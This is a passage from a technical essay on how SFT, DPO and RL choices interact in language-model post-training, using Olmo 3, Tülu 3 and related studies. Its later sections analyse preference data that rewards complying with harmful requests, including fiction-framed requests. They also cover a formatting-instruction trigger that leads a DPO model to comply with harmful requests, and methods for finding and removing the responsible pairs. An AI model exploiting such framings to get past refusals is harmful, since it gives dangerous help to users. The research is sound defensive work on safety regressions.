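Pass@64 was the better predictor in all four cases. The loss on held-out SFT examples predicted about as well when only the amount of data and the number of epochs varied, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. This loss rises when the model starts to memorize its training data, even though the benchmark score can keep rising with further SFT. The team couldn't use this loss to compare different selections of examples, because it also depends on how closely the held-out examples resemble the ones the model trained on.

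Qwen3 is missing from these correlations because its models performed so similarly after RL that there was little difference to predict. For some models, then, RL may erase most differences from earlier training, in which case neither predictor helps. The study also covers only mathematics, so every benchmark measured the skill that RL was training. In Olmo 3, the starting models converged most on that skill.

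Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the SFT loss instead, training models on solutions to logic puzzles and then running the same RL on each. One loss, TopLogP, counts only the tokens to which the model already assigns at least a set probability. For Qwen3-1.7B, it gave the best score before RL and the worst after it, below even ordinary SFT. This may be because TopLogP makes a model more reliable at what it can nearly do already but teaches it little that is new.

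Zhang and colleagues suggest a more general cause. The SFT examples come from another model, and some of them contain steps that the student would rarely follow up in the same way by itself. The student learns to start down a path that it can't continue, and during RL it has to unlearn this. Their method, PEAR, therefore gives each token $y_t$ in a response of $T$ tokens a weight based on the tokens that come after it:

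$$G_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the example, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The weight is small when the student is much less likely than $\pi_\beta$ to continue as the example does. The method caps the ratios and the weights because a product over thousands of tokens could otherwise become extremely large or small.

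After identical RL, Qwen3-4B averaged 43% on five mathematics benchmarks when it had started with PEAR and 39% when it had started with ordinary SFT. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 41% and 35%. PEAR did not always beat ordinary SFT before RL, so a team that chose its SFT method by pre-RL scores could have rejected it.

PEAR's largest gains may partly reflect a weak baseline, because ordinary SFT with these settings seems to have harmed some of the models. A 1.5B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 reached 39% with PEAR and 14% with ordinary SFT. Another 1.5B model reached 28% after the same training with ordinary SFT, and the 8B model with ordinary SFT finished behind the 4B one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 25-point gain to an unusually large mismatch between the distilled model and the model that wrote the SFT examples.

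Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of their models by pass@k did not always match the ranking after RL. They changed the loss, while Kang and colleagues had varied the data and the number of epochs, and that may be why pass@k worked less well for Zhang and colleagues. A different loss could raise pass@k in a way that doesn't help RL. Chance may also play a part, because the logic test seems to have had only about 80 puzzles, given that most of its printed scores are multiples of 1.25%.

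Neither study included preference tuning, which Kang and colleagues describe as an optional stage between SFT and RL and leave to further work. Their results give reason to doubt rankings made before RL, but they don't show how often RL would change the ranking of DPO checkpoints. The doubts about pass@k seem especially relevant to DPO because it changes the loss as well as the data.

### A lower-scoring DPO checkpoint that finished ahead

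In Olmo 3 Instruct, the ranking of two versions of the preference stage reversed after RL. Ettinger and colleagues put a length limit on some of their preference pairs, which shortened the model's answers but lowered its mathematics scores. After RL, the model with the length limit performed better than the one without it. Its scores also improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while the other model showed signs of instability or decline sooner.

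The team conjectures that this happened because RL for the 7B model allowed at most 8,000 tokens per response, and a model that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer can make better use of that limit. If this is right, the advantage depends on the RL settings and might shrink or disappear with a higher limit. The team gives no scores in its account of the comparison, so the size of the reversal is unclear.

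But it affected how they chose the final model. They ran RL from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave better answers in informal tests, and chose only after seeing the results.

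## Which math, coding and instruction-following skills get worse while the average rises?

The length limit in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data lowered mathematics scores, and the team could weigh that loss because it looked at mathematics separately. An average can hide a fall in one skill after a training stage if another skill rises enough to offset it. The clearest case is the 405-billion-parameter model that Lambert and colleagues trained with the Tülu 3 recipe.

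| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| HumanEval | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average, including safety | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

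DPO raised the average by 2.2 points. AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that counts for a tenth of the average, rose by 19.4 points and accounted for about 89% of the gain. The other nine scores, including a safety score that fell by 2.2 points, rose by only 0.3 points on average. DPO improved instruction following and knowledge but lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain that fall, because MATH has 5,000 test problems. Answer format might, since Lambert and colleagues found that a more tolerant way of finding the final answer could raise a MATH score by up to ten points, and even that method may miss some answers. They also did little tuning at this size because each run was expensive. DPO had raised MATH by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 points at 70B, so checking the smaller models for regressions would not have revealed the problem.

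The smaller models scored lower on some other tests. DPO lowered BigBench-Hard by 2.1 points at 8B and 0.9 at 70B, and HumanEval by 2.3 and 0.5. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages still improved the models on harder, unseen tests of reasoning and coding, which is true at both sizes except for coding at 8B. The 8B model's score on the unseen coding test, BigCodeBench, fell from 11.5 to 9.5 with DPO and to 7.4 with RLVR, so it went from solving 17 of the 148 problems to solving 11. Six problems is a small difference, but the model's HumanEval score fell too. Both tests use pass@10, so a model can lose points by writing less varied attempts, and its accuracy on a single attempt may have fallen less.

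### Which losses recur in Olmo 3?

The table shows the scores Ettinger and colleagues report on a wider set of benchmarks after SFT, then DPO, then RL. The 32B Think model has two RL scores, one after 750 steps and one after 2,300.

| Benchmark | 7B Think | 32B Think | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.1 / 96.2 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 / 74.6 / 71.6 | 73.5 / 76.0 / 76.8 / 80.6 | 12.7 / 35.2 / 67.8 |
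| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 72.5 / 78.1 | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 / 40.5 / 45.0 | 43.1 / 45.2 / 50.6 / 53.4 | 15.5 / 33.3 / 42.2 |
| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 / 83.7 / 86.6 | 88.8 / 89.1 / 89.8 / 88.6 | 69.0 / 82.1 / 84.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 / 60.6 / 66.5 | 70.5 / 74.5 / 76.0 / 80.1 | 30.6 / 51.1 / 61.7 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 / 79.1 / 81.5 | 85.9 / 87.8 / 88.2 / 88.8 | 71.7 / 79.4 / 79.5 |
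| HumanEval+ | 88.2 / 91.4 / 89.9 | 90.0 / 91.6 / 91.4 / 91.5 | 80.8 / 85.7 / 86.7 |
| MBPP+ (short Python tasks) | 63.2 / 63.0 / 64.7 | 66.7 / 67.2 / 68.0 / 68.3 | 61.5 / 63.6 / 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.5 / 83.3 | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 89.0 / 93.8 | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 / 28.3 / 41.6 | 37.0 / 34.4 / 47.6 / 68.1 | 29.7 / 36.3 / 39.7 |
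| MMLU | 74.9 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 85.3 / 85.2 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 |
| PopQA | 20.8 / 24.7 / 23.7 | 33.1 / 37.0 / 31.9 / 30.9 | 23.7 / 28.5 / 25.0 |
| GPQA | 45.8 / 48.6 / 46.2 | 55.7 / 57.6 / 58.1 / 56.7 | 41.3 / 47.9 / 48.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 74.2 / 69.1 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 |

For 7B Think, DPO raised the average of these sixteen benchmarks by 2.2 points, about the same as for Tülu 3 405B, but AlpacaEval 2 accounted for only a fifth of the gain. Most of the gain came from skills such as coding and harder mathematics. But scores on MATH and IFEval each fell by 2.0 points.

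To measure evaluation noise, Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each. The typical standard deviation between evaluation runs was 0.25 points on MATH and 0.88 on IFEval. The 7B scores are means of three runs, so the standard error of a difference between two stages is about 0.2 points on MATH and 0.7 on IFEval. The fall on MATH is far larger than its standard error, and the fall on IFEval is nearly three standard errors. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

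The MATH score fell by two points while both AIME scores rose by about five, which is odd because all three tests contain competition problems. MATH is the easier test, and the SFT model already solved most of it, so the two-point fall means that the DPO model made about a third more errors there. DPO may have made the model better at hard problems and slightly less reliable on easy ones, but Ettinger and colleagues do not investigate this. At 32B, DPO instead raised the MATH score, slightly in the Think model and by 12 points in the Instruct model.

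The loss in instruction following recurred, at least in the Think models, where DPO lowered both IFEval and IFBench scores at both sizes. The size of the IFEval loss at 32B is uncertain, because a second table in the same report shows a drop from 83.7 to 82.3. In the Instruct models, IFEval hardly changed (+0.3 at 7B and −0.4 at 32B), while IFBench rose by 1.9 points at 7B and 6.6 at 32B.

The preference data are the most likely cause. The Think models were trained only on Qwen3 pairs, while the Instruct models were also trained on judged pairs. In the 7B Instruct development runs, the Qwen3 pairs alone lowered IFEval, and adding the judged pairs reversed almost all of that loss. About 23,000 of the 200,000 Think prompts included precise constraints, so a shortage of relevant prompts doesn't seem to be the problem. But Ettinger and colleagues don't mention checking whether the chosen response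 met the constraints and the rejected one broke them. That was the difference between the responses in Tülu 3's constraint pairs, which did raise IFEval. A run that filtered the Think pairs for the same difference would test this explanation.

### Is a loss that RL repairs harmless?

After RL, the 7B Think model scored higher than its SFT version on MATH, IFEval and IFBench. Tülu 3 405B also ended with a higher MATH score than it had after SFT. The earlier losses may not have mattered, because RL trains the same skills and would have brought them to the same level anyway. Alternatively, part of the RL training may have gone into undoing those losses, and without them the finished model would have been better or needed less RL.

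In the 405B run, RL raised MATH by 7.4 points, but 3.5 of those only made up for the loss during DPO. Lambert and colleagues report that MATH had risen by more than five points after 25 of the run's 75 steps, so the model had recovered the loss by then. They ended the run early for lack of compute, while MATH was still improving. Recovering the loss may therefore have taken up steps that would otherwise have brought new progress.

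But the first few points may have been easy to regain. This model's RL prompts came only from MATH's training set and included worked examples much like those in the evaluation, and the reward extracted answers the same way the evaluation did. If DPO had mainly disrupted the format of the answers, RL on these prompts would have restored it quickly, and an SFT model with its format intact would not have gained those points.

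To tell the two readings apart, a team would run RL from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoint, on the same prompts, and test the skill at regular intervals. If $t_a(s)$ is the number of steps that a run from checkpoint $a$ needs to reach score $s$, the delay due to DPO is

$$d(s)=t_{\text{SFT+DPO}}(s)-t_{\text{SFT}}(s)$$

If the delay disappears at scores above the SFT model's starting point, the loss was harmless. If it remains at, say, 30 steps, DPO added 30 steps to the RL needed for that skill. The team would also need to track the other skills, in case the DPO model caught up on MATH by getting worse at them.

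The four-model comparison for Olmo 3 comes close to this test, and its result suggests that the loss on IFEval was mostly harmless. But neither that comparison nor the published training curves for the two starting points include MATH, so they don't show whether the 7B model's loss on MATH delayed its later progress.

Measuring pass@k before and after DPO is a first check that takes less compute. If pass@k held steady while single-attempt accuracy fell, the model probably still has the skill, and RL should recover it easily.

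### A loss that depended on the length limit

Sometimes a later stage seems to restore a skill that the model never lost. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe a one-billion-parameter model built only for mathematics. After training it to imitate a larger model, they applied length-normalized DPO to the mathematics pairs from the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think's preference data, and then ran RL. They evaluated the stages twice, once with answers limited to 61,440 tokens and once to 126,976.

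| Benchmark | DPO, short limit | DPO, long limit | First RL run, short limit | First RL run, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +3.4 | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.9 |
| AIME 2026 | +1.9 | +9.5 | +4.0 | −2.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 | +5.7 | +9.4 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 | −2.3 | +7.7 | +10.6 | −2.0 |
| APEX Shortlist | −1.5 | +9.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 |
| BeyondAIME | −4.9 | +6.6 | +13.0 | 0.0 |
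| ArXivMath | −4.7 | +4.2 | +9.7 | +1.4 |
| Average | −0.3 | +7.8 | +8.4 | −0.6 |

With the short token limit, DPO lowered four of the seven scores, and RL then appeared to reverse the losses and raise scores much further. With the long limit, DPO raised all seven, and RL added nothing on average. DPO had lengthened answers by an average of 7,000 to 24,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. On ArXivMath, the average answer reached 65,128 tokens, which exceeds the short limit, so the evaluation cut off many answers. RL trained the model under the short limit and taught it to finish sooner, making its ArXivMath answers about half as long. The shorter answers are useful in practice, but RL did not make the model better at math.

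Prignano and colleagues warn that the two sets of evaluations also differed in how many requests the server handled at once. This difference seems unlikely to change what gets credit for an eight-point gain, but the result comes from one small, specialized model.

The same effect probably doesn't explain why Olmo 3's 7B Think model lost points on MATH. Its evaluations allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. Hitting that limit should have lowered AIME scores more than MATH scores, because harder problems need more working, but the AIME score rose. A team can rule the effect out by reporting the share of answers that hit the limit at each stage.

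### RL on one kind of prompt

RL can also cause regressions. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on the 7B Think SFT model with only IFEval-type prompts and, separately, with their full RL mixture. With only the IFEval-type prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as IFEval scores rose. A response can satisfy every constraint and still be a poor answer, and the program that checks the constraints doesn't reward other qualities. With the full mixture, the model reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score. The paper shows these results in a chart without printed values, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

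Ettinger and colleagues credit the chat part of the mixture. This makes sense, but a language model grades the chat responses, as in AlpacaEval, so the mixture trained something close to what AlpacaEval measures. The comparison shows that mixing can protect a skill that is in the mix, but it provides less evidence about other skills.

They also found that training on a single domain produced higher rewards in that domain than training on the mixture did, but not better benchmark scores. They suggest that mixing may stop the model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. A simpler explanation for the lower reward is that the mixed run had trained less on each domain by any given step, but that would not by itself explain why its benchmark scores were no lower.

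Mixing general chat prompts into RL did not stop chat scores from falling at 32B. About a fifth of the Think RL prompts were general chat, yet AlpacaEval 2 fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 after 750 steps and 69.1 after 2,300, the same score as the SFT model. The Instruct model lost 9.9 points during RL, even though 29% of its prompts were chat. Scores on PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure subjects, also fell during RL in all three models in the table, after DPO had raised them by four to five points. 32B Think ended 2.2 points below its SFT score. PopQA scores vary by less than 0.2 points between evaluation runs, so this pattern is unlikely to be evaluation noise, but Ettinger and colleagues don't discuss it.

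These losses are hidden in the average, much as the loss on MATH was in Tülu 3 405B. 32B Think's average rose by 3.8 points from the DPO checkpoint to the end of the long RL run, and IFEval and IFBench accounted for more than three quarters of that gain. The RL data included the types of constraint used in IFEval, so the rise on that test partly reflects direct training on them.

In Tülu 3, narrow RL data did less harm. Half of the RLVR prompts for the 8B and 70B models carried checkable constraints and the rest were mathematics. Nothing rewarded good chat, but AlpacaEval 2 scores still rose slightly at both sizes. At 8B, the three benchmarks that RLVR trained for (GSM8K, MATH and IFEval) gained 6.3 points in total, while the eight other capability benchmarks together changed by 0.1. At 405B, where all the prompts came from MATH, only the two HumanEval scores fell by a point or more.

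One possible reason is that Lambert and colleagues kept a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When they weakened it, the model drifted further and its average score usually fell. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, both about two points above the released model, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty and report that this did not lead to over-optimization. AlpacaEval scores fell at 32B, which makes that less certain, although the Olmo 3 runs differed in many other ways, including length. Running the same mixture with and without the penalty would show whether the penalty protects chat performance.

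### Does mixing at the SFT stage have a price?

Training data for one skill can make another worse before preference tuning begins. To choose the Think SFT data, Ettinger and colleagues started from 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind at a time. All five additions raised the average of nine benchmarks, but four lowered HumanEval+. The largest trade-off came from instruction-following examples, which raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 and the average by 6.7 points but lowered HumanEval+ from 35.4 to 25.0.

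HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and the same addition lowered the score on MBPP+, another coding test, by just 0.8 points, so the coding loss may be smaller than it looks. The team kept some of every kind of data it tested because each helped on at least one benchmark. The final mixture contained far more coding examples than these small trials. The trials can help identify possible conflicts, but they don't show what the full mixture lost.

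### Averaging checkpoints

Another remedy is to average the weights of the model before and after a stage:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=w\,\theta_{\text{before}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. The hope is that the merged model keeps most of what the stage taught and loses less of what the model could do before.

Prignano and colleagues inserted two short SFT stages on problems from the model's weak areas after the second RL run, when the reward had stopped improving and training had become unstable. They observed that SFT adds new abilities but can make the model worse at producing coherent answers of its own, so after each SFT stage they averaged the new checkpoint with the one from before that stage. They started the last RL run from the second merged model.

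At the long limit, that merged model scored 1.8 to 13.3 points higher than the second RL run on six of the seven benchmarks and 2.3 points lower on ArXivMath. But the SFT examples also included solutions by newer and larger models, with traces of up to 131,000 tokens. Prignano and colleagues give no scores for the SFT checkpoints before averaging, so the new data alone could explain the gains. All seven benchmarks test math, so they can't show whether averaging protected any other skill.

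Prignano and colleagues directly compared merged and unmerged models only before post-training. They trained three copies of the pretrained model on the same 6-billion-token mixture, with different data orders and learning rates, and averaged the copies into one merged model. With a prompt that opened a reasoning trace, the separate copies scored between 71.6 and 74.6 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the merged model scored 80.2. But when the prompt did not open a trace, the merged model scored 63.5 on GSM8K, compared with 80.5 for the original pretrained model. They suspect that the examples in the prompt suited GSM8K badly and affected the merged model more. They did not use this merged model for post-training.

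Olmo 3 Think's final SFT model is also a weighted average of two checkpoints, which were trained at different learning rates. Ettinger and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two. Averaging takes little enough compute to try after any stage, but these reports don't establish that it prevents regressions between stages. A team could check this by testing the model before a stage, after it, and averaged at several values of $w$.

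### When to stop

A team can also limit the damage by choosing an earlier checkpoint. In the first two Limite 1B runs, the reward eventually collapsed, and Prignano and colleagues went back to steps 213 and 179. But a team that watches only the reward can miss losses in specific skills. In Olmo 3's 7B Think run, the reward kept rising in every domain while AIME 2024 fell 3.0 points and HumanEval+ fell 1.5 points from their DPO scores.

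Lambert and colleagues tested the 8B model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. This lets them detect a decline on those two tests, but it can lead them to choose a checkpoint that has lost other skills.

Even if you track every score, there may be no single training step that suits all skills. Between steps 750 and 2,300, Olmo 3's 32B Think model gained 20.5 points on IFBench and 5.6 on AIME 2025, but lost 5.1 on AlpacaEval 2, 1.4 on GPQA and 1.2 on BigBench-Hard. The losses on GPQA and BigBench-Hard are small enough that another run might not repeat them. Chat performance was already past its best by step 750, while instruction following was still improving at step 2,300.

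## Does preference tuning weaken safety inside a full recipe?

Safety is another skill that can get worse while the overall average rises. The two main open recipes both report a single safety average after each stage, and their results conflict on whether preference tuning lowers it.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

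DPO lowered Tülu 3's average safety score by 2.2 points and raised Olmo 3's by 1.9. Both changes are small. The 405B Tülu 3 model regained 1.2 points during RLVR even though all its RL prompts were math problems, so the average can apparently move by about a point without any safety training.

A safety average also combines two opposite errors, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A model scores well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, which a model should answer. Tülu 3's average covers six tests, including these two. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful ones and answers 75% of the harmless ones scores 85%. A model that refuses 80% and answers 90% gets the same score, even though it complies with four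 times as many harmful requests. If a suite has more harmful prompts than harmless ones, a model that becomes more willing to answer everything will lose points.

Another weakness of the Tülu 3 figures is that Lambert and colleagues' unseen suite contained no safety tests, so they could not check whether the safety scores carried over to new tests.

### Finding what the pairs reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, looked for an explanation in the preference data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct and then ran DPO on the Instruct preference pairs. Both datasets are part of Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3.

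Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or discussing religion. This autoencoder had about 65,000 features. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which layer it read and which texts it learned from, so anyone repeating the work would need to check.)

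The team grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters, each representing a broader concept. It then sorted about 260,000 preference pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts that appeared in either response, ignoring which response was the chosen one. For each pair $i$ and each feature cluster $R_m$, it measured how much more often the concept appeared in the chosen response:

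$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>\tau\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>\tau\}\bigr)$$

Here $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the fractions of the chosen and rejected responses on which feature $g$ fires, and $\tau$ is 1%. A positive value means that more of the concept's features appear in the chosen response. The team then compared the average of $u_{i,m}$ inside each group of pairs with its average outside the group and kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

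Sorting the pairs without using the preference labels avoids a circular result, because groups built from the difference between chosen and rejected responses would show that difference by construction. Comparing each group with the rest of the data corrects for general tendencies. For example, chosen responses are often longer, and longer responses show more of almost any concept.

A global average could easily hide a safety problem. If the chosen responses refuse harmful requests in most of the data but comply in one group, refusal may look well rewarded overall, but comparing the groups can reveal the exception. A second version of the method starts from the prompts instead and looks for concepts that the pairs reward only on certain kinds of request.

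Dolci contained groups of pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. Ai2's (2026) post about Goodfire's work gives the example of requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction or a hypothetical scenario.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the method's predictions with the actual differences between responses from the SFT and DPO models. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the main version of the method and 58% in the version that starts from prompts. The prompts for this check came from Dolci itself, so the 90% figure shows that the method can predict what DPO will teach on familiar prompts, but is weaker evidence about behaviour on new ones. The figure also covers all kinds of concept, including formatting.

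### Fewer refusals of both kinds

The team then tested safety on four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3.1-32B. In all four, DPO on Dolci made the model comply with more harmful requests than its SFT version did. The DPO models also refused fewer harmless requests, including the XSTest questions that only look dangerous.

Bhalla and colleagues at one point describe the result as worse performance on both HarmBench and XSTest, although refusing fewer of XSTest's harmless questions is an improvement. XSTest also contains unsafe questions, so a combined score could still have fallen. They chart the changes as percentages of the SFT result, which shows the direction of each change but not how safe any of the models was. After a 10% fall in refusals, a model that had refused nearly every harmful request would still refuse nearly 90% of them, while one that had refused half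 would refuse 45%.

The pattern could mean that DPO made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it left that ability intact and made them more willing to answer in general. A team could test this by varying how readily each model refuses, for example by steering its activations, and plotting refusals of harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones. If the DPO model can match the SFT model's refusal rate on harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones than the SFT model does, it has only become more willing to answer.

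### Four ways to change what DPO learns

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of safety while keeping the rest of what DPO teaches. They start from a standard result about training with a reward $r$ and a penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$. The best possible model under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

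They then treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that the preference data favour. If compliance with unsafe requests is one of those concepts, the aim is to take its term out of the sum. They consider four ways of doing this:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the individual tokens, that show the unwanted concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
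- Activation steering shifts the model's internal activations during training, so that they already account for the concept and the weights don't need to change to express it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.

Reward shaping fits easily into DPO. If $s_u$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, the loss becomes

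$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+\lambda\,\bigl[s_u(x,y_w)-s_u(x,y_l)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The added term partly satisfies the loss from the start when the chosen response shows more of the concept, so the model learns less from that pair. It learns more when the rejected response shows more of the concept. At the start of DPO the two rewards are equal, so every pair's gradient has a weight of 0.5. A correction of 2 would reduce that weight to 0.12 for a pair that rewards unsafe compliance and raise it to 0.88 for a pair that rewards refusal.

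This may explain why reward shaping did best. Across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much, though not necessarily all, of DPO's improvement on general benchmarks. Filtering can stop a model from learning from bad pairs, but it cannot give the good pairs more weight. With reward shaping, a developer can raise $\lambda$ to get more refusals, though setting it too high somewhat reduces capability.

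The team first tried activation steering on the chosen responses, which worked poorly. Training weakened the direction in the model's activations that controlled refusal, as if the model had learned to compensate for the steering. Steering on the rejected responses worked better, but not as well as reward shaping.

Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and often none at all, so the team left it out of the safety results. In an earlier test, however, the researchers had planted a trait, such as cheerfulness or a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the SFT and DPO data, and inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced it substantially. Success on the planted traits did not reliably predict success on the safety problem in Dolci.

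Treating the reward as a sum also assumes that the concepts are independent, and they often aren't. When the team trained against a single formatting habit, such as bold text, the model usually produced fewer tables and emoji as well. The same could easily happen with safety, since a score meant to detect refusal of harmful requests may respond to refusal in general. A developer who rewards that score could end up with a model that also refuses harmless questions, and the training would look successful if the developer tested only harmful requests.

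### A trigger that standard tests can miss

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied the older OLMo 2 and tested the cause more directly. (Aranguri works at Goodfire and also co-wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training*, so the two studies are not independent.) The 7B DPO model sometimes complied with a harmful request when it came with a harmless extra instruction, such as one about the form of the answer, but nearly always refused the same request without it. The SFT model nearly always refused either way.

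They found this by comparing the SFT and DPO models' responses to prompts from real users, not by running a safety benchmark. They represented each change in behaviour as a direction in the SFT model's activations, and did the same for each preference pair by subtracting the average activation for the rejected response from the average for the chosen one. They then clustered the similarities between the two sets of directions, which grouped changes in behaviour with the pairs that might have caused them. Some clusters involved harmless changes, such as bold headings and longer replies to greetings. One linked new compliance with harmful requests to pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

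To search the full dataset for such pairs, they averaged the directions for 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by the cosine similarity between the average direction $v$ and the pair's own direction $v_d$:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v\cdot v_d}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

To check the direction itself, they added it to the SFT model's activations. Compliance with the triggering prompts rose from 0% to 29%, while compliance with harmful requests without the extra instruction barely changed. Ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost roughly $30.

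A high-ranked pair resembles the behaviour but may not have caused it. To test whether the pairs were the cause, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the DPO stage from the same SFT checkpoint after either removing the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels, so that the refusal became the chosen response. They also compared their ranking with one based on gradients and one based on an LLM judge's toxicity ratings. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful responses to 120 triggering prompts, with 100 responses to each. The original DPO model's rate was 7.6%.

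| Pairs selected by | Removed: 3,000 / 12,000 / 30,000 | Labels switched: 3,000 / 12,000 / 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.8 / 8.2 / 6.7 | 7.7 / 5.2 / 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 / 3.1 / 5.8 | 6.7 / 2.6 / 2.5 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5 / 3.9 / 3.6 | 6.9 / 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Activation direction | 5.1 / 3.3 / 2.9 | 6.4 / 6.3 / 1.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8% of the data, lowered the harmful response rate by 63%. Keeping those pairs but switching their labels lowered it by 78%.

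Removing pairs is a cleaner test than switching their labels, however, because switching 30,000 labels at random also lowered the rate, from 7.6% to 5.0%. It also lowered the GSM8K score from 72.5 to 68.5 and raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 6.8% to 10.8%. Each of these changes moved the model back towards the SFT version, which scored 53.8 on GSM8K and refused 14.4% of the harmless questions. Random switching seems to have undone part of DPO's overall effect, and targeted switching probably lowered the rate partly for the same reason. Random removal had little effect, so most of the improvement from targeted removal comes from the choice of pairs.

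Targeted removal also left GSM8K and instruction-following scores essentially unchanged. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, but the rate was above 6.8% in all twelve removal runs, including the random ones. The original model's rate may have been low by chance, since the test has a standard error of nearly two points.

Results also varied between training runs. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, a wider range than the reported confidence intervals would suggest, because those intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. This variation makes the ordering of the three ranking methods uncertain at the smaller data sizes, but it can't explain the fall from 7.6% to 2.9%.

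The researchers then looked at which models had written the chosen responses in the suspicious pairs. Some models, including InternLM, GPT-4o and Gemma, appeared far more often than expected. Using a variant of their ranking, they removed every pair from the four most over-represented models. The harmful response rate fell to 1.2%, and the GSM8K score did not drop. The results table has no control that removes pairs from four other models, so part of this fall could come from having less preference data.

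The grading criteria may explain why so many pairs rewarded compliance. GPT-4o graded responses from 20 models to build OLMo 2's pairs, in a pipeline like Tülu 3's. Tülu 3's criteria, such as helpfulness and instruction following, do not directly reward refusing a harmful request, and a refusal can look like a failure to follow instructions. If OLMo 2's judge used similar criteria, a response that complied in the requested format would often have beaten a refusal. This would also help explain the trigger, because a compliant response can score for following the extra formatting instruction too. Xiao and Aranguri do not test this explanation, but regrading the responses to harmful prompts with a safety criterion would be a simple way to do so.

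### Safety outside English

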